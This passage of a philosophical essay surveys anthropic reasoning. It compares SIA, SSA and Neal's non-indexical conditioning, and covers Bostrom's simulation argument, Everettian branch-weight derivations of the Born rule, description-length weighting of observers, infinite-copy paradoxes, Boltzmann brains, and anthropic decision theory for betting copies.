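Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story about a philosopher who uses it to settle a question in cosmology. In Neal's telling, two theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence. One predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. The philosopher says the first theory is a trillion times more likely because it predicts more observers. Physicists then run an experiment that supports the second theory and has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading. The philosopher still considers the first theory a million times more likely and concludes that the experiment went wrong. Barlow adds that plausible extensions of the reasoning lead to certainty that the universe is infinite.

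Thirders disagree about how much this matters. Barlow thinks the halfer's difficulties are more immediate and fundamental. Neal thinks the philosopher is right if the theories agree about the size of the universe and disagree only about how densely observers fill it. If they disagree about the size, he thinks the story supports no clear conclusion, and he warns that extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes before.

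The conflict with SSA is hard to avoid, because the presumptuous philosopher and the thirder reason the same way. Anyone who prefers 1/3 to 1/2 because two people wake after tails has to explain why the same weighting is wrong when the numbers are ten and ten trillion. Pointing out that our intuitions about such large numbers may be unreliable doesn't explain the difference.

### Conditioning on everything except "I"

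Neal proposes giving up both rules. His method, full non-indexical conditioning, is to take account of everything one remembers, including details that seem irrelevant, such as the name of one's kindergarten teacher. It leaves out only the indexical fact that these memories are one's own. One's evidence is then that *somebody* in the universe has exactly these memories.

Suppose that each of N observers independently has a very small chance ε of having them. The chance that at least one observer does is

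1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε.

A world with twice as many observers is about twice as likely to contain someone with these memories. Neal's method usually gives the same answers as SIA, but it doesn't require a reference class or the assumption that one was randomly selected from a set of observers.

Comparisons between theories should use all the details of your evidence. Barlow criticises a calculation by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki about a universe that goes through many cycles. Suppose there are a thousand cycles, nearly all with observers, and two equally likely theories. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only one is. If you see red, this should favour the first theory by about a thousand to one. But "somebody sees red" is almost certain on both theories, so conditioning on that alone leaves you near even odds.

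Perfect copies create a similar problem for Neal's method, because no further details distinguish them. If the two people in the incubator are bound to have the same experiences, a second person doesn't make it any more likely that somebody has those experiences. The woman's credence in heads on waking is therefore ½. When the lights come on, her evidence is that somebody with her memories sees that she is in room 1. This was certain to happen however the coin landed, so her credence stays at ½. But if she had seen that she was in room 2, she would have become certain of tails. Bostrom's argument was meant to rule out this situation, in which one discovery would support tails but the other supports neither outcome.

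This happens because "somebody sees room 1" and "somebody sees room 2" can both be true, whereas ordinary reasoning about evidence assumes that they are mutually exclusive. If small random differences distinguish the two people, the problem disappears and the credences are very close to 1/3 and 1/2. Barlow proves that conditioning on "somebody observes this" agrees with the thirder's credences whenever no two observers can make the same observation. Neal recommends setting aside universes so large that they are likely to contain several observers with exactly the same memories. That is sensible in cosmology, but it excludes the case of identical copies.

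Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that Neal's method makes everyone a presumptuous philosopher. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She doesn't know the probability that life arises on a suitable planet, so she spreads her credence evenly over many orders of magnitude. If she uses Neal's method, her own existence makes her 99.9% confident that the probability is above one in a thousand.

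Brewer and colleagues therefore add a second factor, the chance that Alice is the one whose evidence we are considering. If there are M observers, this is 1/M, so

P(Alice exists and is selected) = Mε × (1/M) = ε.

The number of observers cancels, and Alice learns only that the universe contains at least one observer. In the incubator case, if the reference class includes only the people in the rooms, this gives the same answers as SSA, ½ and 2/3. It also preserves the Doomsday argument, including a reversed version in which the last person alive should think it less likely that many people lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this and point out that any statistical method will sometimes mislead people with unusual data.

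Brewer and colleagues also claim that the reference class problem is only apparent. Suppose Alice is Welsh and wonders about the populations of Wales and the United States. If her reference class is the people of those two countries, being Welsh is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of them. If the class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, it is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of that bigger group. These conclusions are about different proportions, so they don't conflict. But this doesn't help with the incubator, where both hypotheses already specify how many people there are of every kind. Adding ten outsiders to the class still lowers the credence in heads from 50% to 35%, so the two classes give conflicting answers about the same coin. Brewer and colleagues require the class to be large enough for the question, but it is unclear why the people in the rooms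 wouldn't be enough.

### The simulation argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom applies a principle of indifference to people who are not copies of one another. He supposes that some civilisations will reach a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power, and that some of these will run detailed simulations of their ancestors. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach this stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as lived before the posthuman stage, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

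f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

For example, suppose that one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage and that one in a hundred of those is interested. If each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, the product is 10 and f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. Bostrom thinks that N_I could be far larger. He estimates that a computer the size of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. So unless f_P or f_I is close to zero, f_sim is close to one. (Bostrom assumes throughout that a computer running a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious.)

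So far, this is a claim about how many people of each kind there are. To draw a conclusion about ourselves, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(I am in a simulation | f_sim = x) = x.

Bostrom distinguishes two cases. In the first, all the minds have exactly the same information and experiences as yours. Elga's principle covers this case, which resembles Field's story of the maintenance man who may be one of the brains in vats. In the second, the minds are alike only in being typical human minds, and each has its own experiences. The simulation argument needs the second case because simulated ancestors would lead many different lives, so Elga's principle doesn't apply to them. There is also no symmetry to appeal to, because exchanging you with a simulated medieval farmer would change what each of you sees and remembers.

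Bostrom supports the wider principle with an analogy. Suppose x% of people have a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, with no known connection to anything they could notice. If you haven't been tested, you should be x% confident that you have the sequence, even though the people who have it differ from you in countless ways. He thinks the same reasoning applies to being in a simulation, as long as no information we have lets us predict how simulated experiences would differ from others.

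The analogy makes the principle plausible, but it also shows how much depends on the condition that people have no information about which group they belong to. Geneticists can test people and check whether the sequence goes with any noticeable trait. Nobody has compared simulated lives with unsimulated ones, so we are relying on not knowing of any difference, without evidence that there is none. Weatherson, who criticises Bostrom's principle in *Are You a Sim?*, points out that information about oneself can override a known proportion. For example, someone may know that few human-like agents enjoy spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she does. This doesn't refute the principle, because Bostrom restricts it to people who lack such information. But before applying it, one must decide whether one's own experiences provide that information.

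Bostrom says that this restriction also separates his argument from the Doomsday argument, in which we reason as if we could be any human who ever lives, even though we know roughly when we are living. We can use his principle to decide what to believe *given* a value of f_sim, but not how likely that value is. Someone who accepts SIA might give extra credence to worlds full of simulations because they contain more people, but SSA gives no reason to do so. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) gives a new argument that we are probably in a simulation, but denies that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, must make this more likely.

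## Unequal weights and infinitely many copies

Elga's indifference principle is easy to apply to Al and his duplicate, because there are two of them and each counts once. But in quantum mechanics, counting observers gives odds that experiments contradict. Some methods of prediction give the most weight to whichever observer is easiest to describe. If there are infinitely many copies, the usual laws of probability don't allow probability to be divided equally among them.

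### Counting branches

Physicists describe a quantum system with a wave function, which can combine several outcomes, each with a number called an amplitude. Suppose an experimenter, Alice, measures a particle in the state

√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩.

According to the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the square of its amplitude, so Alice should find "up" two times out of three. Experiments of this kind agree with the rule. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, the wave function divides into branches that hardly affect each other, and each contains an Alice who sees one of the two results. The square of a branch's amplitude is its weight.

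If Alice knows the wave function, she has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll point out that she will be uncertain just afterwards. Laboratory equipment separates into branches in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, but a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so for a moment there are two Alices who don't yet know the result, and each can wonder which branch she is on. If there is one branch for each result, then by Elga's principle she should give "up" a credence of ½. If that were right, experiments would have refuted the many-worlds interpretation long ago.

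Elga's principle applies only within a single possible world, so one way out, which Sebens and Carroll credit to the philosopher Alastair Wilson, is to treat branches as different possible worlds. Sebens and Carroll instead argue that counting branches was never reasonable. In their example, Alice's particle has equal weights for "up" and "down". If her detector records "up", a device belonging to Bob then measures a second particle. Alice hasn't looked at either result. Before Bob's device acts there are two branches, so counting gives "down" a credence of ½. Afterwards there are three, two with "up" and one with "down", so the credence in "down" falls to ⅓, even though nothing has happened to Alice, her particle or her detector. On their view of branching, even quantum events in the Andromeda galaxy split observers on Earth, so anyone who counted branches would have to let those events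 affect their credences too.

### Splitting the heavier branch

Sebens and Carroll replace indifference with the principle that an observer's credences should not depend on her wider surroundings. In the quantum version, Alice's credence in a result should depend only on the joint state of herself and the device that records it.

To derive the odds of ⅔ and ⅓, they add two displays that show playing-card suits. The displays divide the "up" branch into two branches of equal weight, which makes three branches with a weight of ⅓ each. They then compare two ways of wiring the displays:

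| Branch | Detector | Wiring A: displays 2 and 3 | Wiring B: displays 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | diamond, club | heart, club |
| 2 | up | heart, spade | heart, club |
| 3 | down | heart, club | diamond, spade |

Looked at separately, each device is in the same state under both wirings. The detector always has a weight of ⅓ on "down", display 2 has ⅓ on the diamond, and display 3 has ⅓ on the spade. The principle therefore requires

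P_A(down) = P_B(down), P_A(diamond) = P_B(diamond) and P_A(spade) = P_B(spade).

Under wiring B, "down", the diamond and the spade all occur only on branch 3, so the three credences on the right-hand sides are equal. The three on the left must then be equal too. Under wiring A, these results correspond to three different branches, and Alice is certain to be on one of them. Each branch therefore gets a credence of ⅓, and "up", which covers two branches, gets ⅔. The extra displays are part of the surroundings, so Alice should have the same credences without them.

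The argument amounts to splitting the heavier branch until all the branches have equal weight, and then counting them. It also shows why the symmetry proof for copies does not apply to the original two branches. Alice's body is in the same state on both, but swapping a branch of weight ⅔ with one of weight ⅓ changes the description of the world.

Sebens and Carroll also cover cases where several copies share a branch. If copy i lives on a branch of weight wᵢ, her credence in being that copy should be

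P(i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

They illustrate the rule with two versions of Sleeping Beauty in which an evenly weighted quantum measurement replaces the coin. In the first version, two awakenings follow "up" (the equivalent of tails) and one follows "down". All three awakenings lie on branches of weight ½, so each gets a credence of ⅓, and she should be ⅔ confident of "up". In the second version, "up" leads to another measurement, which determines whether she wakes on Monday or on Tuesday. This splits the "up" branch into two branches of weight ¼, so her credence in "up" is only ½. Both versions have three awakenings, two of them after "up", but the credences differ because each awakening within a single branch counts at that branch's full weight, whereas splitting the branch divides its weight between the awakenings.

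### What the derivation assumes

The general form of Sebens and Carroll's principle covers only changes in the surroundings that create no new copies of the observer elsewhere. Without this restriction, all the credence would have to stay with the original copies, leaving none for the new ones. The quantum version drops the restriction because Bob's measurement creates another Alice. Sebens and Carroll admit that dropping it might matter, and they call their derivation provisional.

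Richard Dawid and Simon Friederich object to this step in *Self-Locating Beliefs Won't Move Everett's Mountain*, a short article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. They explain that Sebens and Carroll need the quantum principle because branches either can't be counted or give the wrong odds when counted. They argue that the only support for the principle is the success of quantum mechanics, including its use of the Born rule. If so, the principle can't be an independent reason to accept that rule. Alice's reluctance to let Andromeda affect her credences gives the principle some intuitive support, but someone who thinks every copy matters equally will say that creating a copy is an exception to it.

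Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, objects that if the whole universe branches at every measurement, a distant observer such as Bob may have a local state on each branch that doesn't include the branch's amplitude, which the derivation needs. Sebens and Carroll do stipulate that the description of a branch must include its amplitude. This makes the derivation work, but it means that Alice must treat the weight as a fact about her own branch, although neither she nor her detector could reveal it.

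Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doubts that self-locating uncertainty can make sense of probability in many worlds. David Albert objects that this uncertainty comes too late, since people use quantum probabilities to predict results before they make a measurement. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, answers Albert by treating worlds as separate histories that are alike up to the measurement and differ afterwards. An observer then lives in one history from the start and can be uncertain about its future. Ridley would also divide credence equally, but among small units of the wave function rather than among observers.

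### The dispute over many worlds in 2026

Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, agrees that nobody can count branches. A description with 100 branches may become one with 10,000 at a smaller scale, and the proportion of branches with a given result may also change. Wallace concludes that there is not even an approximate fact about how many worlds there are. He doesn't think this matters for probability, because he identifies objective probability with a branch's weight.

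Adlam and Barandes deny that a weight can become a probability in this way, because nothing selects one of the branches. They point out that we can use a dartboard's symmetry to work out where to expect a dart only if we know something about how people throw, and the many-worlds picture has nothing that corresponds to the throw.

They also consider simply adding the Born rule to the theory. They argue that it could not be a basic physical law, because the basic laws are stated only in terms of the wave function, and branches are approximate structures that emerge from it. It would also be a strange basic rule of rationality, since most possible worlds have no branching wave function for it to apply to. Alice cannot rely on the rule's past success either, because whatever results she has seen so far, every possible series of later results will follow on some branch.

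Wallace's general answer to philosophical objections is that science should usually correct philosophy, not the other way round. He adds that no rival theory reproduces more than a small part of what quantum mechanics predicts, especially in quantum field theory. This is a good reply to someone who just finds it incredible that people branch. It is less effective against Adlam and Barandes, because much of the success of quantum mechanics is in predicting how often each result occurs, and they deny that the many-worlds interpretation predicts this.

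Their argument also has a difficulty. Adlam and Barandes say that the vast majority of branches lack the regularities that would make it reasonable to learn from experience, but they also say that counting branches makes no sense, and by weight the irregular branches are a tiny minority. Adlam and Barandes can still insist that *some* branches are irregular, and that Alice cannot dismiss these as improbable until she has a reason to treat weights as probabilities.

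The dispute also affects what counts as evidence. Suppose one theory gives "up" a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Seeing "up" would normally favour the first theory by nine to one. According to Adlam, an observer in a branching universe who sees "up" learns only which copy she is, because both theories imply that somebody sees it. If nothing determines how she should have divided her credence among the copies, the result gives her no reason to prefer either theory. This would be a serious problem for Sebens and Carroll, who want experiments to test many-worlds theories in the usual way.

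### Positions that are easy to describe

A different kind of unequal weight comes from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which Müller uses in his theory of first-person chances. A learner receives a string of 0s and 1s and considers every computer program that could have produced it. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The learner then uses these weighted programs to predict the next digit.

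If the string records one observer's experiences, simulating her world is not enough to produce it. The program must also find her in that world. McQueen and Müller call the part that does this a pointer, and compare it to a mechanism that tracks your brain inside the galaxy for several years. If it takes m bits to simulate the world and k more to specify the observer's position, the program has a weight of

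2^−(m + k) = 2^−m × 2^−k.

Everyone in the same world shares the first factor, so their relative weights are about 2^−k. (Müller himself denies that you really occupy any one of these positions. He uses the pointer to explain why it will seem to you that you live in a simple world.)

In *A Complete Theory of Everything* (2010), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter treats the observer's position as part of a physical theory. He points out that a very simple theory can describe a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, but that such a theory predicts nothing until it includes the observer's location. He therefore judges theories by the combined length of the description of the universe and the description of the observer's location. A related proposal, UDASSA, gives each momentary experience a weight that depends on how short a program can produce it. The name combines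 the "universal distribution", Solomonoff's weighting, with the "absolute self-selection assumption", under which one reasons as if drawn at random from all such moments according to their weights.

In a world with two rooms, a program needs one bit to choose between them, 0 for the left and 1 for the right, so each room gets a weight of ½, as Elga's principle requires. But if it takes 20 bits to locate Dr. Evil's battlestation on the moon and 23 to locate the laboratory on Earth, the laboratory has an eighth of the battlestation's weight. Each man should then be 89% confident that he is on the moon, even though neither can detect any difference.

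In a long row of rooms, the program has to specify a room number and also show where the number ends. One standard code does this by writing the number in binary and putting a 0 in front for every digit after the first. Room 1 is 1, room 2 is 010, room 3 is 011 and room 4 is 00100. The weights are then as follows:

| Rooms | Bits for each room | Weight of each room | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
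| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| 512–1,023 | 19 | 1/524,288 | 1/1,024 |

With this code, an observer in a row of 1,023 rooms should be about 50% confident that she is in room 1. Under Elga's principle, she should be about 0.1% confident. But the result depends heavily on the code. If the simulation has exactly 1,024 rooms and the program already uses that number, it can identify any room with ten bits, so the weights are equal. A Solomonoff learner combines every program, so in a long finite row most rooms get roughly similar weights, while a few that are easy to describe, such as the first and the last, get much more.

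The choice of programming language matters too. As McQueen and Müller explain, any two universal machines assign weights that agree to within a constant factor. This factor becomes unimportant when a learner has a long record of experience. But it can easily be larger than 8, so another language could reverse the odds between the moon and the laboratory. The method gives almost no definite advice when there are few copies.

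Its justification also doesn't show that most people's first guesses will be right. If everyone in the row bet on being in room 1, all but one would lose. The justification shows only that each person's predictions will eventually become accurate if a computable process generates her data, and people in rooms that are hard to describe may need longer to recover from a bad first guess.

### Infinitely many Morgans

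The weights in the table have one useful property, which is that they add up to 1 even if the row of rooms never ends. Equal weights can't do this. Suppose there are countably many copies, meaning that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that an observer gives the same credence c to being each of them. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability of at least one of a numbered list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. She is certain that she is one of the copies, so the rule requires

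c + c + c + … = 1.

A uniform distribution would give every copy the same credence c, and the credences must sum to 1. If c is 0, the sum is 0. If c is greater than 0, the first n copies have a total credence of nc, which is more than 1 when n is greater than 1/c. So no countably additive distribution is uniform over a countably infinite set of copies.

This creates a problem for the symmetry proof as well. In a corridor of identical rooms that is endless in both directions, moving every room one place along leaves the description unchanged, and repeated moves can carry any occupant to any other's position. If credences depend only on the structure of the world and one's position in it, every occupant must get the same credence. For this corridor, that premise is inconsistent with countable additivity. Weighting by description length avoids the contradiction only because a program has to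 start counting from some room, and nothing in the corridor determines which.

Weatherson uses infinite cases to argue against Elga. In one, Dr. Evil duplicates a woman called Morgan infinitely many times and numbers each Morgan's leg in invisible ink, starting from 0. By indifference, each Morgan has credence 0 that she has any particular number, and credence 0 that her number is below a million, although she is certain that she has some number. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, would not have objected to these credences. He rejected countable additivity because it rules out an even distribution over the whole numbers.

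Weatherson then makes the case harder to accept. Dr. Evil makes the Morgans immortal but wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes on each one's right leg how many times their memories have been wiped. If L is the left number and R is the right number, how likely is it that L is at least as large as R?

Suppose L is 57. Only 58 values of R, from 0 to 57, are small enough, and infinitely many are too large, so by indifference the probability is 0. The same holds for any value of L. Suppose instead that R is 68. Only 68 values of L, from 0 to 67, are too small, so the probability is 1, and the same holds for any value of R. Morgan knows that learning L would make her certain of one answer and learning R would make her certain of the other.

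She has not quite contradicted herself. To conclude that the probability is 0 *before* she learns L, she would have to assume that if every possible answer to a question would give her the same credence, she should already have that credence. In cases like this one, the assumption depends on countable additivity, which she has given up. Weatherson finds the assumption more plausible than Elga's principle, so he counts the case as good, though not conclusive, evidence against Elga.

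A trickster could exploit Morgan by selling her a ticket that pays a euro if L is at least R, telling her L, and buying the ticket back for half what she paid. If she refused to pay anything for that ticket, he could sell her the opposite one and tell her R. Weatherson doesn't rely on this argument, because clever opponents can also exploit anyone who sets no upper limit on how good things can be and has infinitely many possibilities open. His solution is to give Morgan a range of credences. If she learns L, her credence that L is at least R might range from 0 to some number that gets closer to 1 as L increases, so learning L no longer forces her credence to 0.

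An obvious reply is to apply Elga's principle only when there are finitely many copies. This avoids the contradiction, but it is odd to require equal credence for a billion Morgans and not for infinitely many. Another reply is to require only that each pair of copies have equal credence, and to let all the credences be 0. Weatherson shows why this is too weak. A scientist called Leslie knows that she will wake twice in the night and that the half-life of a new element is between one and two nanoseconds. She gives credence 0 to each exact half-life, and therefore to each completely specific situation she might be in. She would satisfy the pairwise rule even if she were certain, for no reason, that this was her second awakening. To rule this out, the principle has to cover what she should believe *given* that she is in one of two situations, and that stronger version leads to the contradiction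 in Morgan's case.

Taking a limit doesn't help much either. Suppose an endless world has infinitely many red rooms and infinitely many blue ones. The proportion of red rooms approaches ½ if we list them red, blue, red, blue, and so on, but ⅓ if we list them red, blue, blue, red, blue, blue, and so on. Both lists include every room exactly once. Without a reason to prefer one order, the fraction of copies who see red is undefined.

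Cosmologists face a similar difficulty in universes that produce more and more observers forever. Branch weights sometimes remove it. Sebens and Carroll consider a branch on which the density of observers in time grows as e^(ωt) while the branch's amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt). Its weight is the square of its amplitude, so from time 0 onwards the observers' total weight is proportional to

∫ e^((ω − 2γ)t) dt = 1/(2γ − ω),

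provided that γ is greater than ω/2. If γ is smaller than ω/2, the total is infinite and their rule gives no answer.

### Boltzmann brains and typical observers

An extremely long-lived universe that keeps fluctuating at random could also produce Boltzmann brains in exactly your present state, and these could vastly outnumber the ordinary people in that state. By indifference, you should be nearly certain that you are one of these brains. But then your memories of learning physics are probably false, so you have lost your reason for believing in such a universe. McQueen and Müller explain that Carroll calls this cognitive instability, and that one might use it to reject any cosmological model in which these brains outnumber ordinary observers.

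Field's maintenance man is in a less serious position than a Boltzmann brain, because he can be a brain in a vat without being wrong about the world. A Boltzmann brain's apparent evidence has no connection with the universe around it, so any true beliefs it has about cosmology are true by luck.

Adlam's view permits you to think it very unlikely that you are a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. This removes the instability, but the view also permits you to be nearly certain that you are one.

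Müller, who rejects counting, expects your ordinary experiences to continue. McQueen objects that your state may include more than you consciously notice. An insect crawling along a table may have information in its nervous system about the edge ahead, which makes its fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain might similarly contain traces of the chaos around it, and the natural prediction would then be that it disintegrates. Müller answers that nearly all such brains would be almost uncorrelated with their surroundings, because random matter rarely contains information about the matter next to it. Their next experiences would therefore be almost impossible to compress and would get very little weight. This answer is reasonable for typical brains, but it assumes that compressibility determines what will happen to you, and someone who believes in an ordinary physical world has no obvious reason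 to accept that.

The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki question the assumption that we are typical observers. In *Are We Typical?*, a 2007 paper, they imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber humans. They argue that it would be absurd to reject this theory merely because it makes humans unusual in the solar system, since nobody selected us at random from all the intelligent beings there. This is a persuasive objection to using SSA with a broad reference class, but it does less to solve the problem of Boltzmann brains. You know that you don't live on Jupiter, whereas a Boltzmann brain in your state has all the evidence you have at that moment.

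In a later paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Hartle and Srednicki treat the assumption about which copy we are as a separate hypothesis and test it together with a physical theory. A cosmologist could then combine a model full of Boltzmann brains with the hypothesis that we are ordinary observers, and compare that pair with others. If she instead combined the model with an equal division among all the copies, she would have to doubt the evidence for the model. This instability is a reason to give up at least one of the two, but it doesn't determine which.

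## How copies should bet, and what counts as selfish

Suppose that everyone in the incubator's dark rooms, one person after heads or two after tails, can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two people in the tails world reason identically, so either both buy or neither does. The most a person should pay therefore depends both on her credence in tails, which is 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA, and on how she accounts for this link between their decisions.

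On causal decision theory, an agent considers only what her own choice will bring about, so she ignores the other woman's purchase. On evidential decision theory, she also considers what her choice is evidence for, and if she buys, the other woman almost certainly buys too. Suppose she wants the two of them together to gain as much as possible. The most she should then pay is as follows:

| | SSA | SIA |
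|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Evidential decision theory | £2/3 | £4/5 |

The last price is too high because it counts the second woman twice, once in the credence and once in the winnings. If everyone buys at 75p, one person loses 75p after heads and two people gain 25p each after tails, an average loss of 12.5p per run.

A woman who stops buying at £2/3 could hold either credence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* uses this fact to defend halfers against a well-known trap. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each awakening she accepts another that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. A halfer may consider each bet fair, but together they lose her £5 however the coin lands. The philosopher Rachael Briggs pointed out that a halfer falls into this trap only if she is also a causal decision theorist. An evidential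 halfer turns down the second bet because she realises it will lose her £20 in total if the coin lands tails.

### Deciding without credences

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the question of what the woman should believe. His theory uses only the coin's ordinary probabilities, the agents' values, and the fact that identical agents in identical situations choose alike. It rests on three principles:

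1. Anthropic diachronic consistency: an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences.
2. Irrelevant outside details: if identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they decide in the same way however the situation came about.
3. Irrelevant inside details: if two situations have the same set-up, the same possible combinations of decisions, and the same value for each agent under each combination, the agents decide in the same way in both.

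The first principle is enough for a Sleeping Beauty who cares equally about all her awakenings. On Sunday she works out which price she would want her later selves to accept, and she commits them to it. In the incubator case, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, so Armstrong uses the second principle to treat the case as if the machine had copied an original woman. To support this, he imagines someone offering to restore Beauty's memories of Sunday just long enough to help her decide. It seems she shouldn't pay for this, since the memories would tell her nothing useful.

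Only selfish agents need the third principle. A causal decision theorist could object that it treats the copies' choices as linked even though none causes the others. Armstrong replies that even a causal decision theorist would want everyone else to follow the principle, including her own future copies, so selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits them all.

In anthropic decision theory, two agents' decisions are linked if some combinations of their choices are impossible. A linking is self-confirming if it is true whenever both agents believe it. For example, two copies who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they believe they will choose differently, they still choose alike, because they reason identically from that belief, so this linking is not self-confirming. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then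 chooses the action with the highest expected value given that linking.

This lets the theory cover agents who are not exact copies. In Armstrong's example, each agent has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. They can safely assume that they will choose alike at a price of 60p, but not at 68p. If they both assumed it at 68p, an agent who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should agree to divide the gains.

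### Adding and averaging

A copy-altruist cares about every copy as much as about herself, but she still has to decide how to combine their gains. If everyone pays £x and she adds the gains, the expected value of buying is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she averages the gains over the people who exist, it is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x,

which is positive when x is below ½. Someone who cares only about a cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and who gives all her winnings to it, should pay up to £2/3, because the cause gets two payments after tails.

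So a copy-altruist who adds bets like a thirder, and one who averages bets like a halfer. The similarity extends to the reference class. Suppose that the averaging woman also cares about Ω outsiders whom the bet doesn't affect. The average gain is then 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails, and the average loss is x/(1 + Ω) after heads. She breaks even at

x = (2Ω + 2) / (3Ω + 4).

This rises from 50p with no outsiders towards £2/3 with many, and it always equals the credence in tails that SSA gives when the reference class includes the same number of outsiders. Armstrong compares the way the reference class affects what a halfer believes to the way the population affects what someone who averages will do.

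Averaging also produces a version of the Doomsday argument. Suppose an event X, with probability p, would ensure humanity's survival and bring the total number of humans to Ω. Otherwise the total will be only ω. Another event, Y, is equally likely and has nothing to do with survival. An agent who averages must choose between a coupon that pays £1 on X and one that pays £1 on Y. Their values are

X: p/Ω and Y: p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

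If p is ½ and the totals are 200 trillion and 200 billion, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her as the first. She considers X and Y equally likely, but prefers the second coupon because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. This makes her look as if she is betting on doom. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her values, which is right for someone who really cares about the average. It doesn't help someone who has no such values and wants to know how long humanity will last.

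Armstrong assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra pound is worth as much as the last. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Sleeping Beauty instead maximises the growth rate of her wealth. This keeps her bets before the experiment consistent with her bets at each awakening and protects her from sure losses. It also gives a familiar price. Suppose she spends a fraction f of her wealth on coupons at each awakening and carries the result over from Monday to Tuesday. The expected logarithm of her growth is

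½ × 2 log[1 + f(1 − x)/x] + ½ × log(1 − f),

and a small purchase raises this only if x is below 2/3. But this is one woman with one bank balance. Two people from the incubator would each have their own, so they would still have to decide whether to add or average.

### Two kinds of selfishness

Each woman in the incubator might care only about her own money. As Adlam points out, a copy who can't tell which one she is can't choose a strategy that benefits her more than the other copies. But she can still ask what the shared strategy is worth to her.

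Armstrong at first thought that a selfish woman should pay up to 50p. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), he argued that if she pays £x, she loses £x after heads and gains £(1 − x) after tails, and doesn't care what the other woman gains. An averaging copy-altruist uses the same numbers, so by an early form of the third principle, the two should make the same decision.

In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Beluga argued for £2/3 instead. In Beluga's thought experiment, each of the two rooms already contains a gnome before the coin toss, and after heads the machine puts its one person in either room at random. A gnome who sees a human should be 2/3 confident of tails, for the same reason as Prince Probability when he finds a Beauty in the lab he opens. The gnome exists however the coin lands, so this is an ordinary inference from evidence.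 If he adopts the human's selfish goals, he will recommend paying up to £2/3, and Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

The gnome isn't always a good adviser. If he reasons the same way for a copy-altruist who adds up the copies' gains and losses, and remembers that the other gnome will give the same advice, he recommends paying up to 80p, which is too much. The other forum user in this dispute, lackofcheese, traced the error to the gnome in the empty room. A copy-altruist minds if the only person in existence loses money, even if that person isn't her. A gnome who cares only when there is a human in his own room leaves out this loss. A gnome advising a selfish human leaves out nothing, *provided that* she doesn't care what happens in worlds where she doesn't exist.

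The argument also works without gnomes, as lackofcheese shows in comments on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In this version, the machine creates two people, Jack and Roger, after tails, but only one of them, with equal chances, after heads. Jack ignores the world that contains only Roger, so he should pay up to £2/3.

Armstrong accepted this reasoning but noticed that a selfish man could also reason differently. After heads, one person exists, with exactly the memories and character that Jack would have had. Jack might regard that person as himself, whatever his name. In the 2017 paper, where the two are called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, Armstrong calls the first attitude physical selfishness and the second psychological selfishness. They come from two theories of personal identity, one based on physical continuity and the other on psychological continuity. With Jack's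 name, the comparison is as follows:

| World | Probability | Physically selfish Jack | Psychologically selfish Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value of buying | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The two attitudes differ only in the second row, which describes a world where an identical copy exists in Jack's place. In the tails world, Jack doesn't care about Roger's winnings under either attitude.

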